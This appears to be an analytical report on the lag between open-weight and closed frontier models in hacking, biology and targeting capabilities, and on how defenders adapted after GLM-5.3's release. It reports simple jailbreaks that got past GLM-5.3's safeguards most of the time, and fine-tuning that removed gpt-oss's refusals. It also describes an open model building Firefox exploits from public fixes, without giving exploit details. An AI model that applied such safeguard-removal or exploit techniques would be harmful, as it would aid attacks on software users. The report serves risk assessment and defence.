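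CAISI puts every model on one scale, with an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing. The theory gives each task a difficulty and each model an ability, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. This lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests. A 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task, and a 200-point gap means about 3.2 times. If the leader solves a task half the time, a model 200 points behind solves it about 24% of the time. A model's position on the scale doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's position from ExploitBench alone, so it gave that estimate a wider margin of error.

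CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading US systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That would put GLM-5.3 level with the leading US systems of late April, after both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had appeared. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months would put it level with those of about February, before either model had appeared. The two groups therefore disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has reached the April level.

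Part of that disagreement may come from how testers convert a score into a number of months, since closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in early February and 80 on 7 April, and an open model released on 28 August scores 77. A tester who treats 77 and 80 as equal within the margin of error will date the open model's level to April and report a lag of 4.7 months. A tester who uses the date of the last closed model it matched or beat will report 6.7 months. The three-point difference, which could be noise, adds two months to the lag. A small shortfall affects the measured lag more when the jump is larger, and AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen.

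The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. ExploitBench covers one program, and GLM-5.3 did very well on it. Epoch AI's hacking index draws on many benchmarks, so a model that is strong on a few and ordinary on the rest will appear further behind. Anthropic's comparison covers the skill that led it to restrict Mythos Preview, so it is more relevant to a fixed threshold on exploit building. Epoch AI's figure better reflects general hacking ability.

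It is also unclear from these figures whether open models lag less in hacking than in other fields. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 put the lag at 4 months in hacking and 6 months across all abilities. Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in hacking and 4 months in general. But Epoch AI's general figure dates from May, three months before GLM-5.3, so its two figures cover different models. Its previous general estimate, from October 2025, was three months, so by this measure the general gap had widened slightly while the hacking gap measured by AISI was narrowing.

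### How the forecasts did

Anthropic expected comparable models to appear 6 to 12 months after Mythos Preview, between October 2026 and April 2027. By Anthropic's own tests, a comparable model, GLM-5.3, arrived more than a month before that period began. By Epoch AI's index, no open model had reached the April level by mid-October, so Anthropic's forecast could still come true.

When AISI published its 4-to-7-month figure in July, it warned that the figure didn't predict whether open models would replicate the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Adding 4 to 7 months to 7 April would have put the match between 7 August and 7 November, and GLM-5.3 came out in the first half of that period. AISI's older figure of 6 to 10 months would have put it between October 2026 and February 2027, which was too late. The warning was still sensible, because Z.ai gained its hacking ability through a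 large investment in post-training, and past gaps gave no sign that a developer would make one.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai's founder predicted an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of 2026. He is about half right so far, since Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed it on ExploitBench. In June, Pukar Hamal of the company SecurityPal AI argued that China lacked the advanced chips and data for a competitive frontier model, as quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). He may still be right about the frontier, but two months later a Chinese company had come close to matching a four-month-old model without new pre-training.

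### Evidence for a shorter delay, and for a longer one

One objection is that part of the ability was never scarce. In April, researchers showed that small open-weight models could reproduce some of the bug analyses that Anthropic showcased. Two months later, Axios noted that people could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Aisle, a security company, claimed that its AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests, though it sells those agents.

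This counts against any claim that finding flaws was a new ability in April, and open models may have matched that ability with almost no delay. It is weaker evidence against the claim about exploits. Explaining a bug that Anthropic has already described is easier than finding it in a large program, and both are different from building a complete attack. In July neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 could reliably build a complete attack, and Kimi K3 couldn't do it at all on ExploitBench.

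Z.ai's own figures show the same split between finding flaws and exploiting them. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later and still restricted Anthropic model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, but 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Nobody outside Z.ai had verified these numbers when the company published them.

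GLM-5.3 clearly trails newer closed models in building attacks. Anthropic counted complete exploits by Mythos Preview in about 14% of attempts, while the best models that CAISI tested in July managed 20 of 41, or 49%. Different test conditions may explain part of that difference, but it probably also reflects three months of progress at the frontier. In Irregular's separate tests, leading closed models finished 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, and GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13. The scenarios were not identical, so these fractions only roughly measure the gap.

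This lag matters less to an attacker than to a company comparing products. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their safeguards off to measure their full ability, but customers can only buy versions with the safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's protected models. So for someone without special access, GLM-5.3 may already be the most useful hacking model available, although it is far from the most capable.

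GPT-6 Astra, the model that finished 9 of Irregular's 10 scenarios, went to its first customers in September 2026. If open models trail it by 4 to 7 months, as AISI found for earlier models, an open model will match it between January and April 2027.

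## How long have open models taken in biology and other weapons work?

The delay in hacking has a clear start because Anthropic had already seen Mythos Preview build working attacks. In biology, the leading companies tightened their protections before they had shown that any of their models could help a novice make a weapon. An open-weight model probably reached the level that first prompted those protections within about thirteen months. It is less certain that such a model would help a novice much in a laboratory, and the largest public experiment on this found no clear benefit.

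### When companies judged the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which adds defences against misuse for weapons and against theft of the model's weights by sophisticated criminals. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not yet determined that the model needed these protections. Its policy at the time required the stricter standard whenever it couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had started preparing earlier, when its newest model did not require the standard, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

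OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run commands on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the system card for the model it released the next month, gives the same reason. In December OpenAI was still treating its recent models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, as High in biology.

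Anthropic was firmer in 2026, finding that its models reach CB-1, the threshold for significant help to people with basic scientific training, but not CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare specialists. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but still fell short of CB-2.

Under a fixed-capability threshold in biology, open models' delay could therefore be measured from mid-2025, when companies could no longer rule out the danger, or from 2026, when Anthropic said its models had reached a capability level. Those dates are at least half a year apart, about as long as open models' entire delay in hacking.

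### Two open models against the 2025 level

A few weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. Then they trained it further on biology questions, with access to a web browser.

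The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an earlier open-weight model. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High capability threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below it, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

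OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so on some of these tests an open-weight model caught up in about four months. But OpenAI did not consider o3 dangerous. OpenAI was also judging its own release, and it didn't give rival open models the same extra training, so it probably understated what those models could do.

By the following summer the best open-weight model was much stronger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful uses). The article gives no scores, so the exact lag in biology alone is unclear.

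CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results describe the model's safeguards rather than its skill.

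CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which belongs to a family that OpenAI treats as High in biology. If GLM-5.2 is as good at biology as it is overall, an open-weight model had reached the precautionary level by 16 June 2026, eleven months after ChatGPT agent and about thirteen after Claude Opus 4. Some other open model may have done so earlier. GLM-5.2's ability in biology is uncertain because CAISI's overall scale combines hacking, software, mathematics and general science, and includes no test of work on pathogens. SaferAI did test biology, and its finding points the same way.

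Developers of open models often ask a different question, namely how much a release adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. Meta did something similar for an open model of its own. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it ran public and private biology tests, some of them close to the steps of making a harmful agent, and concluded that publishing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of the two catastrophic outcomes in its own policy. (Meta also labels these CB1 and CB2, but they are not Anthropic's levels.)

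This comparison can hide when a model crosses a fixed-capability threshold. Suppose the dangerous level is 12 points above the best open model on some test, and each new release adds 3 points. Every developer can truthfully report a small gain, but the fourth release reaches the dangerous level.

### Why the tests can't fix a date

A hacking test has a clear result because the attacker's program either runs on the target machine or doesn't. Biology tests are mostly written questions, and models now score about the same on most of them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss was 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

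CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and GPT-5.5 at 95.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The gap is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, the same two models scored 39.3% and 70.5%, a gap of nearly eight standard errors. An evaluator who relied on GPQA might conclude that there was no delay.

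Refusals distort scores as well. The unmodified gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's tests, a set of long written answers about biological threats, because it declined to answer, but after the extra training it scored above the human experts. Most of that gain probably came from its willingness to answer, though Wallace and colleagues also credit some to greater ability in biology. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) draws a general rule from this problem. Since anyone with the weights can improve the model, evaluators should count an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower measured ability than a closed one. Applying that rule would move the open models' crossing date earlier and shorten the delay by an amount that depends on how much hidden ability further training can bring out.

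Even a perfect written test would not measure whether someone can keep cells alive, handle tiny volumes accurately and notice when an experiment is going wrong. To measure whether a model helps with these skills, researchers have to test novices in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials. The five tasks together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that researchers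 use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models' clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

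Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the procedures, completing 21 of 22 monitored steps more often than the other group. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

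The trial does not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of success, for example from a 6.6% success rate to about 12.4%.

Participants in this trial could use Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3 a month earlier, and they used versions without the filters that block dangerous answers. For about the last two weeks they also had GPT-5. The trial would probably have detected a very large advantage for novices if these models had provided one. Its failure to find one is modest evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI took their 2025 precautions before the danger from novices was real, as precautions are supposed to be taken. It's harder to say whether a 1.4-fold improvement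 would count as "meaningful" help under OpenAI's definition or "significant" help under Anthropic's, because neither definition includes a number.

The result will also soon be out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since better models, specialised biology tools and more practised users would all raise the effect. Forty per cent of the participants given models never uploaded a photograph for analysis. On the other hand, the trial split the work into separate tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. By CAISI's overall measure, GLM-5.2 is level with a closed model released after the trial ended, so a downloadable model can probably now provide whatever help the participants received.

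### Publishing a model without the knowledge

If dangerous biology is mostly knowledge, a developer could train a model without that knowledge and publish the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text on dual-use biology from the training data. The resulting models kept their general ability but did poorly on proxy questions for knowledge of biological threats. They still did poorly after up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. By contrast, OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed that refusals are easy to train away.

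OpenAI tried a milder version on gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini. The two findings are compatible because *Deep Ignorance* set out to remove the subject altogether, whereas after OpenAI's cut a fact that appeared in a hundred documents would still be in about fifty, and a model can learn it from those.

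Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking because the dangerous part of biology is a fairly narrow literature that most customers never need. Finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes most of the knowledge an attacker needs, so a developer who filtered out that knowledge would be left with a poor programming model. The hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also grew faster during post-training than the company expected, which suggests that much of the skill comes from practice on long tasks rather than from particular documents.

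Leaving this knowledge out of models also hinders legitimate researchers who need it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks that models carry out as agents, supports a proposal to keep the most dual-use abilities out of widely available models and offer them to accredited scientists after an identity check. The proposal would allow tiered access to abilities such as operating laboratory robots, and would require safeguards in every model against helping users evade the checks that companies run on DNA orders.

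The evidence that filtering withstands an attacker is still limited. The hostile training used 300 million tokens, about one ninety-thousandth of the corpus on which Z.ai trained GLM-5, and a well-funded group could use far more. An attacker could also connect a filtered model to the web. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improves scores on biological-risk tests. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people with little money or machine-learning skill, the same people the companies' novice thresholds concern.

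A filtered model could be among the most capable in the world and still be well below a fixed-capability threshold in biology. A frontier-tracking rule based on training compute would cover it anyway.

### Finding people and guiding drones

Much military work is closer to coding than to virology, so filtering would protect less against misuse there. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of closed and open models on finding people from their online posts and writing flight software for a simulated drone. Kimi K3 was the newest open-weight model Anthropic tested.

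| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph, median error | 37 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Locating a person's home from a week of posts, median error | 20.1 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Drone reaches a parked, easily visible vehicle | 70% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
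| Drone reaches the vehicle, average of nine settings | 13% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The photograph test used 6,000 public images with the location data hidden. Expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game about recognising places, have a median error of 174 km, and mid-ranked players 1,714 km. However, players can look around the scene, while the models saw only one picture. In the test on posts, models estimated the locations of 1,697 users from a 2010 collection of tweets, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Sonnet 5. Anthropic also invented social-media accounts and asked models which ones belonged to the same person. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium cases but worse on the hard ones.

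Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights 3.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was still far behind on photographs and on the drone, so the delay for those abilities is longer than 3.6 months. Anthropic published no results for GLM-5.3 that would help estimate that delay. The gap on posts was already small.

There is again no agreed starting date. Wallace and colleagues list biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement as the categories OpenAI's policy tracks, which leaves out conventional weapons. Anthropic calls the abilities of open models "concerning" and has added filters to its own service after catching customers misusing Claude for weapons work, but its post doesn't set a threshold. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the post's arguments that filters on closed models are necessary and that democracies should preserve their lead in chips. The drone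 results come only from simulation, and a real group would still need hardware and materials. Anthropic regards the scores as a lower bound on the models' abilities because the models worked alone, without the internet or a human partner.

The two kinds of task may call for different thresholds. Whether a drone gets through depends partly on the defences it meets, so the gap between an army's models and its opponent's matters a great deal. A private person has no comparable defence. Anthropic points out that most people are protected from being tracked less by secrecy than by the cost of paying analysts to search through their data. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a set of posts that would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. A government that wants to identify protesters benefits from that saving whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. Kimi K3 can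 already place about one photograph in six within a kilometre.

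## What happened once advanced hacking ability could be downloaded?

Hacking is the first ability for which a developer held back a model as too dangerous and a downloadable model later did about as well in that developer's own tests. In the 143 days between the two releases, defenders found far more software flaws than they fixed. Over the next ten weeks, researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could attack a major browser cheaply, and a series of serious flaws became public. By early November there was still little evidence that criminals had used open models to cause a new kind of harm.

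### When the buffer opens and closes

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, which can happen before any model has that ability. It ends when models with the ability are widely available. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

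She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited nonproliferation would make it end later, and she values the current practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years behind. Better forecasting of specific dangerous abilities would let it start earlier, and she welcomes companies' trials of how much their models help people make bioweapons. For hacking, she would use the time to prepare the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models' abilities into widely used security software, and plan for recovery from major attacks. She describes these ideas as a non-expert's sketch.

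For hacking at the level of Mythos Preview, the buffer began by 7 April and ended around 28 August. It lasted about 14 days longer because Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights after announcing the model. It could easily have been shorter. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, so from then on anyone able to repeat Z.ai's post-training could have ended the buffer. Toner had warned that new techniques might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

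Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the measures that defenders can take. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of spread of a given ability. In their account, someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. Restrictions on models act on development and spread. Adaptation acts later, in three ways:

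- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, for instance by denying attackers something they need or by punishing them.
- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage once an attack has succeeded, for example through backup systems and rapid repair.

They compare this to pedestrian deaths in Britain, which fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Under this scheme, finding a flaw protects nobody, and a repair counts as defence only when it is running on the attacked machine.

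### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

About 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, its engineers credit both the better model and better ways of steering models and filtering their results.

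In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems, to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic published fuller figures on 6 October. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Developers had released over 9,300 patches, and only 33 organisations had supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. If each patch closed one flaw, developers had fixed about 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because one patch can close several flaws and a company can repair its own online service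 without publishing a patch.

Open-source software is the weakest part of the record. It is also the part that outsiders can check.

| Date of the figures | What they count | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| Early September | Everything Anthropic's scans had flagged, mostly not yet reported | 26,153 | 202 or 421 |
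| 2 November | Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 629 |

People have to check each finding before a maintainer can act on it. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated serious and judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be serious ones. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then had to write a fix, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies that scanned their own code moved much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Opus 4.7.

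Independent analysts are less impressed than Anthropic. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Among flaws with two severity ratings in the ledger, Claude had rated 91.5% serious, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% serious. Someone else had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, responding to the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic's reason is that attackers could use the details before users have updated. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can't check the largest claims for now.

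Garrity calculates that Anthropic's project has fixed 0.8% of its findings, but this understates its progress because most of the findings are unreviewed candidates. The queue of reported flaws is a better guide. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws on its dashboard on 2 November, 208 more than Garrity had seen there about eight weeks before, or about 26 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if no new reports arrived. An attacker needs only one working flaw and doesn't have to wait for a review, a report or a release.

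### Published fixes that users don't have yet

A finished fix can help attackers before it reaches users. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships the version that contains them, and security specialists call this interval the patch gap. Anthropic studied 18 Firefox fixes using closed models and found a median gap of 19 days. That is short by industry standards, since fixes to business software often take many weeks or months to reach users.

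*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The model used only information that was public when each version came out. The attacks would have exposed the files, including saved passwords, on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The team allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

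The $1,000 figure excludes most of the research cost. The team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, much of it on preliminary tests and a realistic test environment, and a real attacker would also have to pay some of that, but only once. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

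Closed models have already gone further. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports Anthropic's claim that one of its unreleased models combined four flaws to escape Chrome's protections in a laboratory test. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If the claim is right and open models remain 4 to 7 months behind, they might be able to escape Chrome's protections some time between February and May 2027.

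The Firefox result is strong evidence that delivering fixes has become the slow step. If an attacker needs two days to exploit a fix and users wait 19 days for it, the attacker has 17 days to use the attack. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which still leaves up to five days. The many fixes that came out of Glasswing therefore also create a risk, since each published fix gives attackers a hint about a flaw in the version people are still running. Disguising the fixes hasn't solved this. Mozilla already describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), and GLM-5.3 succeeded anyway.

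Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to users faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Thomas reports in *Firefox* that on 29 October Mozilla announced a plan to stagger fixes for different layers of the browser's defences. Withholding a fix is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it denies attackers something they need, while faster delivery is defence.

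Faster delivery would not have fully solved the problem, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla closed on 27 October after the team reported it. An open model could still exploit an unknown flaw in Firefox after Mozilla had searched the browser with several generations of stronger closed models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers, using a specialised closed model, found another 81 flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity.

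No company that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked or refused the work. The team had presented it as a security exercise, but a criminal could do the same. It therefore seems less likely that anyone would notice an attacker who rents computing power, at least for jobs of this size.

### Black October

Five major security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and people in the field began to call the month "Black October". *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron, records what happened to each.

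| Problem | Fixed or blocked | Attacks known by early November |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, a language that runs on most websites' servers | 21 October | First attempt on 17 October, before disclosure; 24 firewalls taken over |
| Flaw in Brotli, Google's data-compression software | 21 October | On the US government's list of exploited flaws, with few details |
| Four flaws in Plex, which runs home media servers | Early August | Cryptocurrency-mining software installed from 17 October |
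| Flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers | 21 October | None reported |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, which issues website certificates | 17 October | None confirmed |

AI's role is best documented for PHP. Researchers at the security firm Calif found the two flaws first and had working exploits by early August, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays WIRED's reporting. They used their own expertise and frontier models that OpenAI provided under a programme for defenders. OpenAI and the Google-owned company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI. Specialists had identified some of the underlying defects in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". For Brotli, OpenAI's researchers used the company's models to build exploits that demonstrated the danger.

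In both cases the documented users of AI were defenders with closed models, but defenders can still lose control of what they find. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, details of the PHP exploit leaked before the fix was ready, and volunteers did much of the patching in a race against attackers. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. The British government took 32 of its services offline, largely as a precaution.

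Few of those attempts seem to have worked. An exploit for the PHP flaws usually has to be tuned to each target, and Wiz saw no fully successful attacks in its own monitoring. The largest confirmed campaign took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of them at an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, which uncovered the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

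Hacktron also tested whether models could tune the PHP exploit for a new target. Frontier models did it in hours, but the open models it tried never managed it, though Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. This is the most direct evidence on open models in October's events, and it suggests they were not yet good enough to drive the PHP attacks.

A lack of reported misuse doesn't show that attackers made no use of open models. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records for customers who misuse their models, but someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware leaves no such record, so misuse of open models is harder to discover.

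The events of October also tested how well defenders could adapt. Cloudflare's firewall rules against the PHP attack were working about nine hours before the public announcement, an example of what Bernardi and colleagues call defence. Alpine Linux, a project that makes an operating system, found that someone had targeted its GitLab server. It could not tell whether the attack had succeeded, so as a remedy it rebuilt the server and reset every password.

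Ordinary users were slower to patch. Wiz's data indicate that the number of exposed machines with the PHP flaws fell by about 67% in a week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one exposed machine. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions had no official patched release, so people using them had to rely on patches from other suppliers or apply the change themselves. Plex had offered a fix for more than two months before anyone attacked its users.

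### Would an open Mythos have been bearable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks before the October disclosures that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but in a pattern that "looks more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His evidence was GLM-5.3, which in his view had reached the same level and had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He added that opponents of open weights were in effect predicting an unprecedented kind of harm, and that events were on course to prove them wrong.

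Lambert had two statements from April in mind. Robert Wiblin had called Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned at Glasswing's launch that such abilities would soon spread, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

After October's disclosures and heavy criticism, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks*. He largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it", and he doubts that "fine" describes an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gives more credit to those who predicted a period of instability but not collapse. He thinks the chaos has so far been limited to companies that run large digital products. He points out that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit is only one of several steps, since a criminal must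 also get people to visit the malicious page. He describes his view as closer to the idea that open models provide balance, which has some force because defenders outside Anthropic's programme could download GLM-5.3 too.

Lambert's original argument is weakest on timing. GLM-5.3 came out after major software companies had spent months looking for flaws with a model as good or better. If Mythos had been released openly on 7 April, attackers and defenders would have gotten the same tool on the same day, when Firefox users were running versions with many of the 271 flaws that Mozilla later fixed. A quiet September would be expected if the danger was exaggerated, but also if the defenders' head start worked. Lambert could answer that the head start can't explain much, since most reported open-source flaws were still unfixed in August. That is a good reply for open-source software but a weaker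 one for browsers and operating systems, whose makers fixed much more of what they found.

Anthropic's warning has also come true only in part. In May it predicted that a comparable model without strong safeguards would make it far cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Epoch AI's $1,000 attacks support the claim about cost, but they don't show that almost anyone could carry them out, because skilled researchers built the test environment. In June Anthropic added that attacks could become much more frequent and less predictable, but nobody has yet shown that successful attacks have become so.

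### What would tell an acceleration from a step change?

Counts of newly published flaws are a poor measure of successful attacks, because they also rise when defenders find and report more flaws. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop* cautions that more published flaws do not mean that successful attacks have grown at the same rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. Counts of attempted attacks are a poor measure too, as the millions of attempts against PHP showed.

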